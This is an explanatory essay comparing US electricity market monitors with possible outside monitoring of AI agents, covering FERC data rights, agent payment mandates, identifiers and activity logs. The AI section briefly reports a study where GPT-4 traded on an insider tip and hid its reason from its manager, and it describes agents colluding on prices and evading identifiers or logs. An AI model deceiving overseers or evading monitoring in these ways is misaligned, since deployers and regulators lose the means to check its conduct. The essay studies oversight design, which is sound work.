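# Independent market monitors as a template for outside monitoring of AI agents

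## What market monitors are and how their position maps onto AI agents

A market monitor is an independent unit or firm that watches a wholesale electricity market in the United States. Its staff look for sellers who push prices up, market rules that work badly, and errors by the market's operator. They report to the operator and the federal regulator, and they publish much of their work. All seven US regions with organized wholesale markets have at least one monitor.

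Independent monitors might also be useful for AI agents. Companies have begun to build AI systems that buy, sell and negotiate with little supervision, and outsiders have few ways to see what those systems do. Electricity markets are unusual, and how much a monitor could help depends on how closely the agents' setting resembles one.

### How the auction sets a price, and how a seller can raise it

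In many parts of the United States, power plants sell their output through auctions. Each region's auctions are run by a non-profit market operator, known in US rules as an independent system operator (ISO) or a regional transmission organization (RTO). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most of these operators. According to FERC, most operators run two linked auctions. In the day-ahead market, the operator forecasts demand, plant owners offer output for each hour of the next day, and the operator picks the cheapest mix that meets the forecast. In the real-time market, it adjusts the mix every few minutes as weather shifts and equipment fails, and settles the difference from the day-ahead schedule.

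Every winning seller receives the price of the last offer the operator needed. Suppose three plants can each supply 100 megawatts (MW) and ask $20, $30 and $50 per megawatt-hour. If demand is 250 MW, the operator takes all of the first two and half of the third, and all three receive $50. An owner too small to move the price does best by offering at cost, because a higher offer only risks losing the sale. In *Market Monitoring*, a policy brief that explains US practice to Indian regulators, Addepalli (2024) considers this the best design for power markets, ahead of paying each seller its own offer.

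The price also varies by location. It reflects the cost of producing the next unit, the energy lost along the lines, and congestion. When the lines into a city are full, no more cheap power can come in from outside, so the operator has to use more expensive plants inside the city.

All of this works as long as no seller can move the price. A seller that can raise it profitably, by asking more or supplying less, has market power. In Addepalli's example, a producer offers 100 MW, the price comes out at $50, and the producer earns $5,000 in the hour. If it holds back 20 MW, the operator has to use a more expensive plant, the price rises to $70, and the producer earns $5,600 on the remaining 80 MW and saves fuel. Buyers lose much more than the producer gains, because they pay the higher price to every seller. If the whole market uses 1,000 MW, their bill rises from $50,000 to $70,000, while the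 producer earns an extra $600.

A producer can withhold power physically, by leaving a plant out of the auction or falsely reporting a breakdown. It can also withhold economically, by offering the power at a price so high that the operator will not take it. Electricity is more exposed to both than most goods. Few customers see the hourly price, so most do not cut back when it rises. And a plant is useful only where the lines can carry its output. Suppose a city needs 500 MW and its lines can bring in only 300. If one company owns all the plants inside the city, the operator must buy 200 MW from that company at whatever price it asks, up to any cap in the rules, even if the company's share of the regional market is trivial. The same can happen across a whole region during a shortage. On a hot afternoon when nearly every plant is needed, a mid-sized owner may become indispensable for a few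 hours.

A high price does not prove market power or manipulation. Prices should rise when supply is scarce, because high prices draw new plants into the market and give customers a reason to use less. Addepalli assigns monitors the primary responsibility for telling scarcity from market power, and adds that manipulation legally requires intent. A company that merely profits from a badly designed rule may therefore have done nothing punishable, and the remedy is then to change the rule.

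### Who may do what

The market operator controls the grid but does not own it. FERC explains that when a utility joins the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), one of the seven operators, it keeps its lines but hands over control of them. "Independent" in "independent system operator" means independent of the lines' owners. The federal rule on regional operators, in eCFR's *Regional Transmission Organizations*, also bars the operator and its employees from having a financial interest in any market participant. The term covers companies that sell or broker power, plus any other entity whose commercial interests FERC finds would be significantly affected by the operator's decisions.

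FERC approves the operator's binding rulebook, known as the tariff, and can investigate and penalize manipulation. State regulators and monitors have no power to do either. What monitors do have is a fixed set of duties. In the rule on market monitoring, 18 CFR 35.28(g)(3), FERC gives them three core functions:

1. They evaluate existing and proposed market rules and recommend changes to the operator, to FERC's staff and to others such as state commissions and participants.
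2. They review how the markets perform and report on it at least quarterly, with a fuller report each year.
3. They notify FERC's enforcement staff of behavior that may need investigation, whether by a participant or by the market operator itself.

The last clause of the third function requires the monitor to report the operator if the operator appears to break the rules, even though the monitor works inside the operator's systems and has access to its data.

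FERC also limited what monitors may do. A monitor may recommend a market design but may not put it into effect or help administer the tariff. In most cases, it also may not carry out mitigation in advance. Mitigation means replacing an offer judged too high with a lower one, often an estimate of what the plant would ask under competition (its reference level). The monitor may calculate reference levels for the operator to apply. CEER's *Marketing Monitoring of USA Energy Markets*, a FERC official's slides on the website of Europe's energy regulators, explains that FERC restricted mitigation by monitors because it saw a potential conflict of interest. A monitor that corrected prices would have to evaluate its own corrections in its quarterly report.

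Two events in November 2026 show how a monitor can vouch for the results of one market and publicly contest the operator's plans for another. The firm Monitoring Analytics monitors PJM, the operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. On November 12, the firm's *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) reported that PJM's energy market had produced competitive results in the first nine months of the year. A week later, Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reported that the firm had joined state ratepayer advocates in opposing PJM's plan to hold a capacity auction in December. (Capacity auctions pay plants for being able to produce, whatever they end up producing.) The critics wanted data centers taken out of the demand forecast first, and warned of a threat to reliability and billions of dollars in unnecessary costs.

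### How monitoring arose

Monitors appeared in the late 1990s, along with the first organized markets. In Order 2000, issued in December 1999, FERC required each regional operator to provide for objective monitoring of its markets to find design flaws, abuses of market power and ways to improve efficiency.

During the California electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, wholesale prices in the state rose many times over, rolling blackouts followed, and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric went bankrupt. Investigators later found that traders at Enron and elsewhere had exploited the market's rules. Twenty-six years later, Hildebrandt's *ISO Department of Market Monitoring plays an important … role* still uses the crisis as the starting point for explaining why California's markets need a monitor.

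Monitoring is older than the crisis and did not prevent it. The legal rules supporting monitors mostly came afterwards. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress set out to make prices more transparent and to prohibit manipulation of energy markets (Campbell 2016, *Electricity Markets*). FERC published a policy statement on monitoring in May of that year. Order 719, which took effect on December 29, 2008, turned policy into binding rules (FERC 2008). It removed monitors from the direct supervision of the operator's management, defined their functions, and required operators to give them data and adequate staff. Operators had been required to have a monitor for nine years before these rules made the monitor's position reasonably secure. Creating a similar office for AI agents will probably take less time than securing its independence, data access and staffing.

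### Internal, external and hybrid monitors

FERC lets each operator choose the form of its monitor. *Independent Market Monitoring* (2024), a factsheet from the environmental group Western Resource Advocates, sorts the seven markets into three types.

California has an internal monitor, the Department of Market Monitoring, whose staff work for the operator. Its director, Hildebrandt, says the unit reports directly to the operator's board, joins working groups on new rules from an early stage, and cannot sanction anyone. SPP also uses an internal unit. PJM uses an external monitor, a separate firm under contract. New England uses both an internal monitor and an outside firm, Potomac Economics.

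These labels don't always match practice. Western Resource Advocates list New York as external because Potomac Economics monitors it, but Addepalli describes a second group of 27 employees inside the operator, which makes the arrangement effectively a hybrid. The internal group screens offers daily, sets reference levels, carries out mitigation and reports to the chief executive. Potomac reports to the board, on a contract that typically runs four years and a budget of around $5 million a year. A hybrid has a practical advantage because FERC allows its internal monitor to perform mitigation as long as the external one checks the quality of that work. Western Resource Advocates recommend a hybrid for at least the first three years of any new market in the western states, so that regulators get more than one analysis while the rules are still unproven.

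The supply of qualified monitors is small. Potomac Economics' *RTO Market Monitoring* lists four of the seven markets as the firm's clients: New York, New England, Texas and the Midcontinent ISO, which covers much of the Midwest. Texas's grid lies mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction, and its monitor answers to the state. Addepalli puts the staff for all four markets at 30 professionals and a few subcontractors. A few dozen economists, engineers and programmers can watch markets of this size because they receive the data in one place and in a standard form.

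### AI agents as buyers and sellers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or payments with little supervision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) illustrates the ambition for agents with a test proposed by one AI executive, in which the agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The products the paper documents are more modest. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could type, click and scroll in a web browser as a person does, which is enough to shop online. Codex, released that May, carried out software projects of many steps. Algorithms already set prices on digital platforms, and German petrol stations began to adopt them in 2017, but these programs are far narrower than a general agent.

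Hadfield and Koh expect agents to shop, set prices and bargain, sometimes with one another. They also give a reason to monitor these agents, which is that developers cannot be sure a trained agent pursues the goal they intended. If each agent's errors were small and independent, a large market would absorb them. But if many agents share a bias, such as favoring one marketplace, or if a third party learns to manipulate them, prices stop reflecting what people want.

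*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which two personal assistants want the same hotel room for their users. The assistants bargain, one gives way, and the other compensates it. Many such deals would involve agents that belong to different people and run on different companies' models, and the paper notes that there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole system. This is where AI agents differ most from electricity markets. A grid operator has to know every plant's offer and output, minute by minute, to prevent blackouts, and the market monitor can use the same information. AI agents can trade without anyone having comparable information about them.

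### Who would take the market operator's place

Electricity markets have monitors, but airlines, trucking and railroads were deregulated without acquiring any. In *Why Do We Have Electric Power Market Monitors?*, Giberson attributes monitoring to the structure of the electricity network, which carries both transactions and information through a common point. He rejects the idea that monitoring is left over from old regulation. The nearest parallels, in his account, are stock and futures exchanges, the credit card industry and the internet. Networks can't be the whole explanation, because gas pipelines also form a network and FERC regulates them, yet Giberson says they have no such monitors. The difference seems to be that an electricity operator clears the trades as well as running the wires. If so, finding an AI counterpart means finding a body that many agents' dealings have to pass through.

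Three kinds of organization could plausibly fill the operator's position: a developer that trains a model and runs the agents built on it, a marketplace where agents trade, and a payment network that moves the agents' money. The table treats each as the operator. This comparison is an inference from the electricity rules and the writing on agent economies; none of the works above makes it.

| Position | Electricity | Developer as operator | Marketplace as operator | Payment network as operator |
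|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Companies that buy and sell power | Deployers (those the agents act for) and their agents, on one developer's models | Deployers and agents on any model, plus human traders | Payers and payees, human or AI |
| Rulebook | Tariff, approved by FERC | Usage policy and contracts | Terms for buyers and sellers | Network rules for banks and merchants |
| What a monitor could see | Every offer, accepted or not, and the grid's condition | Activity logs: inputs, tool calls, messages, transactions | Listings, offers, orders and prices on that site | Who paid whom, how much and when |
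| What it would miss | Private deals outside the auction | The other side of a deal, if it runs on a rival's model | Dealings elsewhere; why an agent acted as it did | Refused offers, bargaining, often the goods themselves |
| Whom it must be independent of | Participants and the operator | The developer and its paying deployers | The marketplace and those who trade there | The network, its banks and its merchants |
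| Regulator | FERC | Split by subject, with gaps | Consumer and competition authorities | Financial regulators |

A monitor placed with the developer would have the fullest record. It could follow an agent across every site it visits and read the messages that led up to a purchase, but it would see only that developer's agents. If two agents from rival developers exchanged messages and settled on a high price, each developer's monitor would have half of the evidence. Independence would also be harder to arrange than in electricity. A grid operator must not have a financial interest in the companies that trade on its grid, whereas a developer earns its income from deployers and its own product would be under review. A developer would almost certainly count as a participant under FERC's definition, if that definition applied.

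A marketplace is the closest counterpart to the grid operator. It writes rules, matches buyers with sellers and records both sides of a trade, whatever model an agent runs on. However, it may not know which traders are AI agents unless something like an agent identifier marks them, and some marketplaces compete with their users by selling their own goods. An agent can also avoid scrutiny by listing its goods on another site, whereas a power plant cannot easily bypass the regional grid. FERC worried about such leakage even in electricity, so operators must periodically assess how behavior in markets run by others affects their own. For a monitor attached to a single marketplace, this assessment would be a large part of the work.

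Payment records cover many marketplaces at once and would show sudden surges in spending or money moving in circles. They would be nearly useless for detecting withholding. In Addepalli's example, the damage comes from 20 MW that the producer never sold, so there would be no payment to record. A monitor at the payment network would need independence from the network and from the banks and merchants whose fees support it, which are different companies from those a developer's monitor would need to be independent of.

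Competing participants are harder to count among AI agents than in electricity markets. In electricity, two plants with different owners count as two competitors. By the same method, a thousand shops that delegate pricing to the same model would count as a thousand, but their agents may respond to events in much the same way and share the same mistakes. If so, counting deployers would overstate how much competition there is. Correcting the count requires knowing which model each agent runs on, and a marketplace or payment network may not have that information.

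The regulator's role is the hardest to match. FERC approves the rules in advance, receives the monitor's reports and punishes violations, all for one industry. No US agency approves a developer's usage policy or a marketplace's terms the way FERC approves a tariff, and the power to investigate an agent's conduct depends on whether the agent was trading shares, selling shoes or moving money. The choice of operator therefore does much to determine which problems a monitor can examine. Someone worried about prices would want to monitor from the marketplace, while someone worried about agents that deceive the people they deal with would want to monitor from the developer. The monitor at the developer would also need a counterpart at the rival developer to read the other half of the conversation.

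## How market monitors obtain data

A market monitor gets most of its data from the market operator's records, which FERC requires the operator to open to the monitor. Companies send the operator this data in order to trade. The monitor asks individual companies only for what the records lack.

### What companies submit in order to trade

Besides its hourly offers, a plant owner sends the operator reports of breakdowns and reduced capacity. Meters record the plant's actual output, which the operator uses to calculate payments.

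The operator's records include much more than offers and output. FERC's *Enhancement of Electricity Market Surveillance and Analysis through Ongoing Electronic Delivery* (2012), usually cited as Order 760, lists the main ones, including estimates of what it costs each plant to produce one more unit and "shift factors", which measure how much a change in one plant's output changes the flow on a given line. Some of the records are purely financial, such as those of virtual offers (bets on the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices, with no power delivered) and financial transmission rights (which pay their holder when congestion makes prices differ between two places). A monitor needs the physical and financial records together because a company can run a plant at a loss to profit on a financial position.

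California's operator, CAISO, has preset sanctions for companies that fail to send accurate and timely meter data or to report whether their plants are available. Larger errors go to FERC. FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025) describes a settlement with two Sonoran West solar companies, which a monitor had reported for giving CAISO wrong information about outages and how much charge their storage held. The companies agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and give up about $2.9 million.

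Even so, errors can last for years. In another case in the same report, a city-owned utility spent several years recording one generator's breakdowns as "reserve shutdowns", the label for a plant that is fit to run but not needed. It made this mistake because it had trained its staff badly, and it collected capacity payments it had not earned. A monitor with full access to the database would have seen the same wrong label, at least until other data in the record conflicted with it.

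### The monitor's rights inside the operator

FERC's monitoring rule requires every operator to write three data rights into its tariff. First, the monitor must have "complete access" to the operator's databases of market information. Second, it must have access to the operator's staff and other resources, so that it can ask an engineer why a line was out of service or why the operator ran an expensive plant ahead of a cheap one. Third, the monitor keeps exclusive control of any data it creates, including data it made by rearranging the operator's own.

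The monitor's exclusive control of its datasets matters most when it is examining the operator. Suppose the monitor combines dispatch records with cost estimates and finds that the operator has been calling on the wrong plants. The operator's managers can dispute the finding, but they have no right to take over the combined dataset.

Monitors also need old records, because a pattern may take months to show. The *Data Collection and Disclosure* section of the tariff of New York's operator, NYISO, requires the operator or the monitor to keep market data for six years, including records of each decision on whether to correct an offer. Companies must keep their own cost records and plant logs for the same period.

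### Asking companies for what the databases lack

Suppose a gas-fired plant usually offers power at $40 per megawatt-hour but asks $90 one cold morning, and the owner says gas became expensive. If the plant burns 7 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas for each megawatt-hour, a gas price of $12 per MMBtu would account for $84 of the offer, while a price of $5 would account for only $35. The grid operator's database contains the offer but may not contain the price the owner paid for gas, so the monitor needs an invoice to check the owner's explanation.

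New York's tariff shows how such a request works. The monitor is to rely mainly on the operator's data. If it needs more, the operator may send the company a request that explains why the information is necessary, specifies the format and acknowledges the duty to keep it confidential. NYISO lists the kinds of information that a company must be ready to provide:

- production costs, such as fuel purchases, the fuel needed to start the plant, and maintenance;
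- evidence for opportunity costs, meaning income the plant gives up by running now instead of later;
- operating logs, including anything that bears on whether a claimed breakdown was real;
- agreements that let one company set the offers or output of a plant that another company owns;
- the names of the company's affiliates;
- other cost data behind the plant's reference level.

Without the control agreements, a monitor could count two plants as competitors when one company decides both offers. A company may ask to black out parts of such a contract, but not the terms on who controls the plant.

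If the information is on the list, the company must provide it promptly and can object only by claiming in good faith that the item is not on the list. The company can object to any other request as irrelevant, too burdensome or extraordinarily sensitive, and the operator then considers whether to narrow the request or add protections. Legally privileged documents are exempt. If the company still does not deliver, the operator can start the tariff's dispute process, agree with the company on binding arbitration, or ask a court or regulator to compel production. A fixed list probably prevents most of these disputes, since the company accepted it by joining the market.

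A weakness of New York's procedure is that the operator both sends and enforces the request, so the monitor depends on the operator's willingness to press a company that may be an important member. Monitors elsewhere have more direct contact with companies. PJM's monitoring plan (2015) allowed its monitor to discuss possible rule breaches with a company and try to settle them informally. These talks were confidential at first, so a company could explain an odd offer without revealing that anyone had questioned it.

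### The duty of candor

A right to ask companies questions is of little use if they can lie without consequence. FERC's duty of candor, in 18 CFR 35.41(b), requires companies that FERC has authorized to sell at market prices to give accurate information whenever they communicate with FERC, a market operator or a market monitor. They may not submit false or misleading information or omit material facts. A seller has a defense if it took due care to prevent the error.

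Under the rule, the false answer is itself a violation. In the gas example, an owner that sends a doctored invoice has broken the rule even if the $90 offer was lawful, and FERC does not have to prove that the owner manipulated the market. Monitors use the rule often. FERC counted possible misrepresentation in at least eight of the 22 referrals (confidential written reports of suspected violations) that they sent in the year to September 2025.

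It is still hard to prove that a company lied about its reasons. One monitor suspected a company of running a plant uneconomically to create congestion, which would raise the company's income from financial transmission rights. The monitor also suspected the company of giving it false reasons for running the plant. FERC's staff requested data, interviewed people and heard a presentation from the company, then concluded that the evidence supported neither charge. The operator's records can show when a plant ran and what it earned, but investigators need documents and testimony to learn why it ran. In other cases FERC's investigators took sworn testimony from employees, which is a much stronger tool than a monitor's request for documents.

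### Data that goes directly to FERC

Before 2012, FERC asked operators for market data case by case. Order 760 replaced these requests with a continuous, automatic and non-public feed from every operator that FERC regulates. FERC argued that automation could reduce the work for both sides, and several commenters agreed. Two trade associations questioned why FERC needed the data continuously, but no commenter disputed its legal right to the data.

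FERC said the feed was not meant to replace the monitors. In practice it provides a second check that does not depend on a monitor noticing a problem. In the year to September 2025, FERC's surveillance staff carried out 1,920 reviews of electricity trading, opened 36 inquiries and sent 10 cases to investigators. FERC also receives quarterly reports from nearly 3,600 companies on the deals they make outside the auctions, and its staff reviewed almost 2.7 million of these private wholesale transactions that year.

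No single operator sees the whole route of a trade that crosses from one grid area to another. Companies schedule these trades with electronic tags, or e-Tags, which record the path of the power, the amount, the timing and the companies financially responsible at each end. Under Order 771, issued in December 2012, companies must copy FERC on their tags, and grid controllers must reject a tag that leaves FERC off. Operators and their monitors can obtain complete tags on request, provided they keep them confidential.

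The tags expose schemes that look ordinary from inside one market. A trader might export power from a region and bring the same amount back by another route, moving prices in favor of a separate position. Only the full set of tags shows that the two trades form a circle. FERC's *Availability of E-Tag Information to Commission Staff* (2015) reports that the tags had helped to identify such circular schedules. It also cites a 2013 settlement in which Constellation, an energy trading company, admitted that it had falsely labeled trades as passing through California to win bids at several border points. The violation included a breach of the duty of candor.

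The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, which represents customer-owned utilities, objected to Order 771. It argued that Congress had given FERC a power to investigate, and that copying FERC on every tag was "permanent surveillance of an entire industry" with no investigation under way. It also denied that FERC could deputize private parties such as monitors to receive the tags. FERC rejected both objections, relying on the powers against manipulation that Congress had granted it in 2005 and on a 1950 Supreme Court decision that an agency may investigate even just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. That argument works for a regulator with statutory powers, but a monitor has none and can demand tags only because FERC ordered the industry to provide them.

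### Keeping the data confidential

Companies would resist handing over their costs and offers if rivals could read them. Publishing too early could also help sellers coordinate their prices. FERC requires operators to release offers within three months, unless it approves a different period, but they must mask the companies' names. Operators may propose a date for revealing the names later. Outside researchers can use the masked offers to study the market, though a knowledgeable rival may still be able to guess which plant made which offer.

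More detailed data stays with the monitor. Under PJM's *Attachment M* (2022), market members may not see one another's confidential data, but the monitor may publish combined figures that do not identify any one company. FERC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of derivatives, receive confidential data whenever they ask.

State regulators face more conditions. A state regulator that wants confidential data from PJM's monitor must first certify to FERC that it can protect the data. The monitor must tell the affected company about each request within two business days. It normally delivers the data within five days, but never before the end of the fourth day unless the company consents. PJM presumes that a request for ordinary market data is reasonable, while a request for internal emails or personnel files gives the company grounds to complain to FERC. A state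 regulator that leaks data can lose its access.

Some monitors are also limited in what data they can give states. *Market Oversight and Data Access*, a draft plan for a new market organization in the western states, notes that California's monitor may not give a state any data designed to help the state bring an enforcement action. New York's tariff has a similar ban. California's utility regulator gets its confidential data mainly from the market operator, through an annual subpoena. The operator answers most of the regulator's requests monthly.

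Monitors can share data with each other under tighter terms. PJM's monitor may pass tags to another region's monitor that is investigating a possible violation or a flaw in the rules, if the recipient must keep them confidential. New York allows wider sharing of protected data between neighboring markets for investigations of market power, manipulation or flawed rules. These provisions let two monitors reconstruct a trade when each can see only half of it.

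### When an operator did not produce documents

FERC's 2025 enforcement report describes a case in which a monitor asked a regional market operator for documents and did not receive all of them. The monitor referred the operator to FERC, whose staff investigated whether the operator had broken its tariff and bylaws. FERC does not name the operator or the monitor.

The staff examined documents from both sides and interviewed the operator's employees. They found no evidence that the operator had withheld anything knowingly or deliberately. After meeting the monitor, the operator had produced documents it had previously left out, and it told FERC it planned to improve its communication with the monitor. FERC closed the case without further action.

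The monitor did get more documents, but only after a dispute, and the operator faced no penalty. The case also shows a limit to "complete access". A monitor can search a database of offers itself, but it has to rely on the operator to find and hand over internal memos and emails, and it may not know that they exist. Access is therefore weakest when the monitor is checking the operator's own decisions, because the reasons for those are more likely to be in emails than in market data.

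### Why one database is enough

The monitor mostly has the right to read records that somebody else collects. This right is valuable because a company must send its offers to the operator to sell in the auction. Private deals between companies are also partly visible, because the power still has to travel over lines that the operator controls. The operator's data include contracts between companies inside its region, and tags cover power that crosses the region's border.

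This also makes the data easy to collect and hard to withhold. The operator would need the data even if there were no monitor, so the monitor does not have to find the traders, persuade them to keep records or merge thousands of private logs. A company that stopped sending the data would also stop selling power through the market.

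## What an outside monitor of AI agents could observe

An electricity monitor starts with one database, whereas an AI agent that buys something leaves records with at least four parties: its developer, the deployer it acts for, the website or marketplace, and the payment network. A monitor of AI agents would have to collect records from each of them and work out which entries belong to the same purchase.

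### One purchase, four sets of records

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to buy 12 chairs overnight for no more than $1,500. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by agents, shows how this might work. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out the steps for a buyer who is away from the screen:

1. The owner approves limits, such as the budget and the type of chair, on a screen that no language model controls. The approval takes the form of two signed documents, or mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
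2. The agent searches, exchanges messages with a seller and fills a cart. The seller signs the final terms.
3. The agent picks out the mandates that cover those terms and signs a second, more specific pair with its own key.
4. The seller checks the purchase mandates. The company that holds the owner's card details checks the payment mandates and issues a token for this payment.
5. The seller's payment processor settles the payment, and signed receipts go back to the agent and the companies that handled the money.

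Each party ends up with a different part of the story:

- The developer can record the owner's prompt, every page the agent read, its tool calls and messages, and any reasoning the model wrote out.
- The deployer, here the café owner, has the instructions and permissions, and knows the reasons behind them.
- The marketplace has the agent's requests, the listing and the signed terms, but nothing from the other sites the agent visited.
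- The payment network has the amount, the time and the parties. According to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), the payment mandate can also show that an agent was involved.

The payment network may not learn what was bought. AP2's *Payment Mandate* contains a hash of the signed terms, a short code computed from them. Someone who already has the terms can check that they match the code, but nobody can recover the terms from the code alone. AP2 also requires a type of signature that stops people from finding the terms by guessing likely carts and comparing their codes. The seller's copy, the purchase mandate, must contain the complete terms under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a companion standard for online shopping.

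Suppose the agent paid $1,400 for the chairs when another site had the same ones for $1,100. There may have been a good reason, such as faster delivery, or the agent may have made a mistake. The seller may have hidden text in its listing that told agents to ignore cheaper offers, or the developer may have trained the agent to favor a business partner. The payment network can see only that the purchase was within the limit, and the marketplace can see only that the buyer was willing. The owner may never learn of the cheaper offer. Only the developer's log contains both offers, but the developer would be the one at fault if it had trained the agent to favor a partner.

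Aviv and colleagues point out that the signatures protect the terms after signing but not the listings, messages and tool results that led the agent to those terms. In an earlier experiment they cite, malicious content changed how a shopping agent ranked products even though the mandates were signed.

The agent's own explanation is also weak evidence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of trading agents built on language models. In one study, GPT-4 received an insider tip, traded on it in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. The paper therefore treats an agent's reasoning as a claim to test and ranks it below records the agent does not control, such as a broker's statement. For the chairs, the marketplace's copy of the listing and the payment receipt could confirm or contradict the developer's log.

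They also list what a reviewer needs in order to reconstruct a decision: inputs with the time each arrived, the reasoning, a link from the order to the intention behind it, the version and settings of the model, and any human intervention. No study they reviewed recorded more than three of the five. These were mostly research systems, whose builders could log whatever they liked. Commercial agents involve more companies. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that no single company in the AI supply chain has a complete picture, partly because each keeps what it knows about risks confidential.

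### Agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures that would give outsiders more information about AI agents: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions. It can be a watermark on an image, or a line in the header of a website request, which is the technical information sent with the request. The simplest kind shows only that some agent was involved. A more specific one identifies a particular agent, and can link to a card that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. For example, a regulator that hears an agent is running financial scams could find the identifier in the transactions, look up the card, and ask the company that runs the agent to investigate or shut it down.

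Cards that name the model would also help a marketplace monitor count competitors correctly when many shops delegate pricing to the same model. An identifier shows who acted but gives little information about why.

Identifiers are also easy to avoid. An agent can ignore the interface that a site provides for software and click through the pages as a person would. The site can test whether visitors are human, but capable agents may pass, and a site that demands identity documents may receive forged or stolen ones. Adversarial users can remove watermarks from images. An agent may also start other agents to do part of its work, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no way to detect this.

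### Real-time monitoring and activity logs

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause the agent or alert someone. It works best for clear rules, such as spending caps and bans on using certain tools or leaking sensitive data. It does not require anyone to store the data, so some cloud providers have offered business customers abuse checks without lasting logs. This helps customers' privacy, but an outside monitor that became suspicious six months later would have no record of the actions that passed the checks.

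The checks also miss behavior that looks harmless in isolation. For example, a 3% price increase by one shop's agent is unremarkable, but it may deserve attention if 50 agents make the same increase within an hour. Chan and colleagues suggest using identifiers to link the agents and looking for correlated price movements. This requires data from many deployers, and often from more than one developer.

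Cost is an obstacle to monitoring, but it can be greatly reduced. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that Anthropic's checks for policy violations originally added 23% to its computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and reserving the expensive analysis for suspicious cases.

Activity logs preserve evidence of what an agent did, in anything from a brief summary to a record of every step. The company that runs the agent can keep logs, and so can websites. Logs matter most when harm takes time to appear. If a hiring agent is biased, for instance, the pattern may show only across many companies and after the agent has stopped running, so the logs need to be kept after that point.

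The records an outside monitor would need often won't exist. Developers can see everything that goes into and comes out of the agents they run, but may choose not to store it, and some let business customers turn logging off or delete the logs. Detailed logs are also expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that storing every model call, reasoning step and message would be impractical, and that much of the data would sit with other companies anyway. They recommend detailed logs for high-stakes agents and lighter ones elsewhere, and cite network security, where companies may record only one data packet in 1,000. Sampling like this works well for estimating how often agents make mistakes, but it would probably miss the two or three messages in which a pair of agents settled on a price.

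A log is also of little use if the party it records can alter it. Ren and colleagues classify even a detailed record as self-report if the agent can rewrite it. The same applies to records a developer can rewrite when its conduct is in question.

### Agents run on open-weight models

All three measures are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent for its customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Someone who runs an agent this way controls its identifier, checks and logs, and can remove all of them.

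Chan and colleagues identify two other sources of pressure. Companies that rent out computing power could notice very large deployments and ask the customer for proof of identifiers or logs. Websites and banks could refuse agents that lack a valid identifier. But the first check would miss a few agents running on private hardware, and the second would miss an agent that passes for a human. Refusing agents without identifiers also pushes people toward agents from a handful of certified companies. To counter this, Chan and colleagues suggest free certification for independent agents, modeled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites.

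When Chan and colleagues wrote, the most capable models were available only through the companies that ran them, so they expected those companies to account for a substantial share of agent activity. This is less reassuring as open models improve. However, when an open-weight agent buys chairs, the marketplace still has a record of the request and the payment network has a record of the payment, so a monitor could observe the purchase even without seeing inside the agent.

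### Protocols and log formats in late 2026

The payments industry worked on standards for AI agents throughout 2026. In March, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced Verifiable Intent, a format that Mastercard developed with Google. It links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase in a record that is hard to alter without detection. In April, Google released a version of AP2 that lets an agent buy while its user is away. That month, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords, took both as starting points for common standards. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its group on how agents prove whom they act for, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its group on payments.

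Other standards divide the records differently. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), the Agentic Commerce Protocol leaves the authoritative record of the checkout with the merchant. The x402 protocol builds payment into the web request, so an agent can pay for a page or service when requesting it. *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project* (Dautner, 2026) reports that American Express, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe have joined the foundation that now looks after x402, which began at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the Singapore-based payment firm Ant International began work on a way to recognize trusted agents across their networks. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* that each network would keep its own approval and risk checks.

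A monitor should expect to handle several formats for some time. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS doubts that any one protocol will win. Adoption is hard to judge from announcements. When Aviv and colleagues tested AP2 for a paper published in August, they found no complete public deployment and had to build their own.

These standards mostly establish whether an agent had permission to pay. That would help a monitor investigate fraud or an agent that exceeded its budget, but it would help much less in determining whether the price was competitive, which is the question an electricity monitor asks most often. AP2 also sends its mandates and receipts only to the parties in the transaction, not to an outside monitor.

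Formats for activity logs are less developed. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now has conventions for agents' steps and tool calls. Ren and colleagues note that these conventions have no fields for facts that matter in finance, such as when a piece of information became available or the intention behind an order. They also found no supervisor that prescribes a record format for agents. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format that covers the model, tools and data an agent used, with built-in rules on who may see the log and for how long.

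### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to keep logs. High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Reed and colleagues add that organizations using these systems must monitor them and keep logs.

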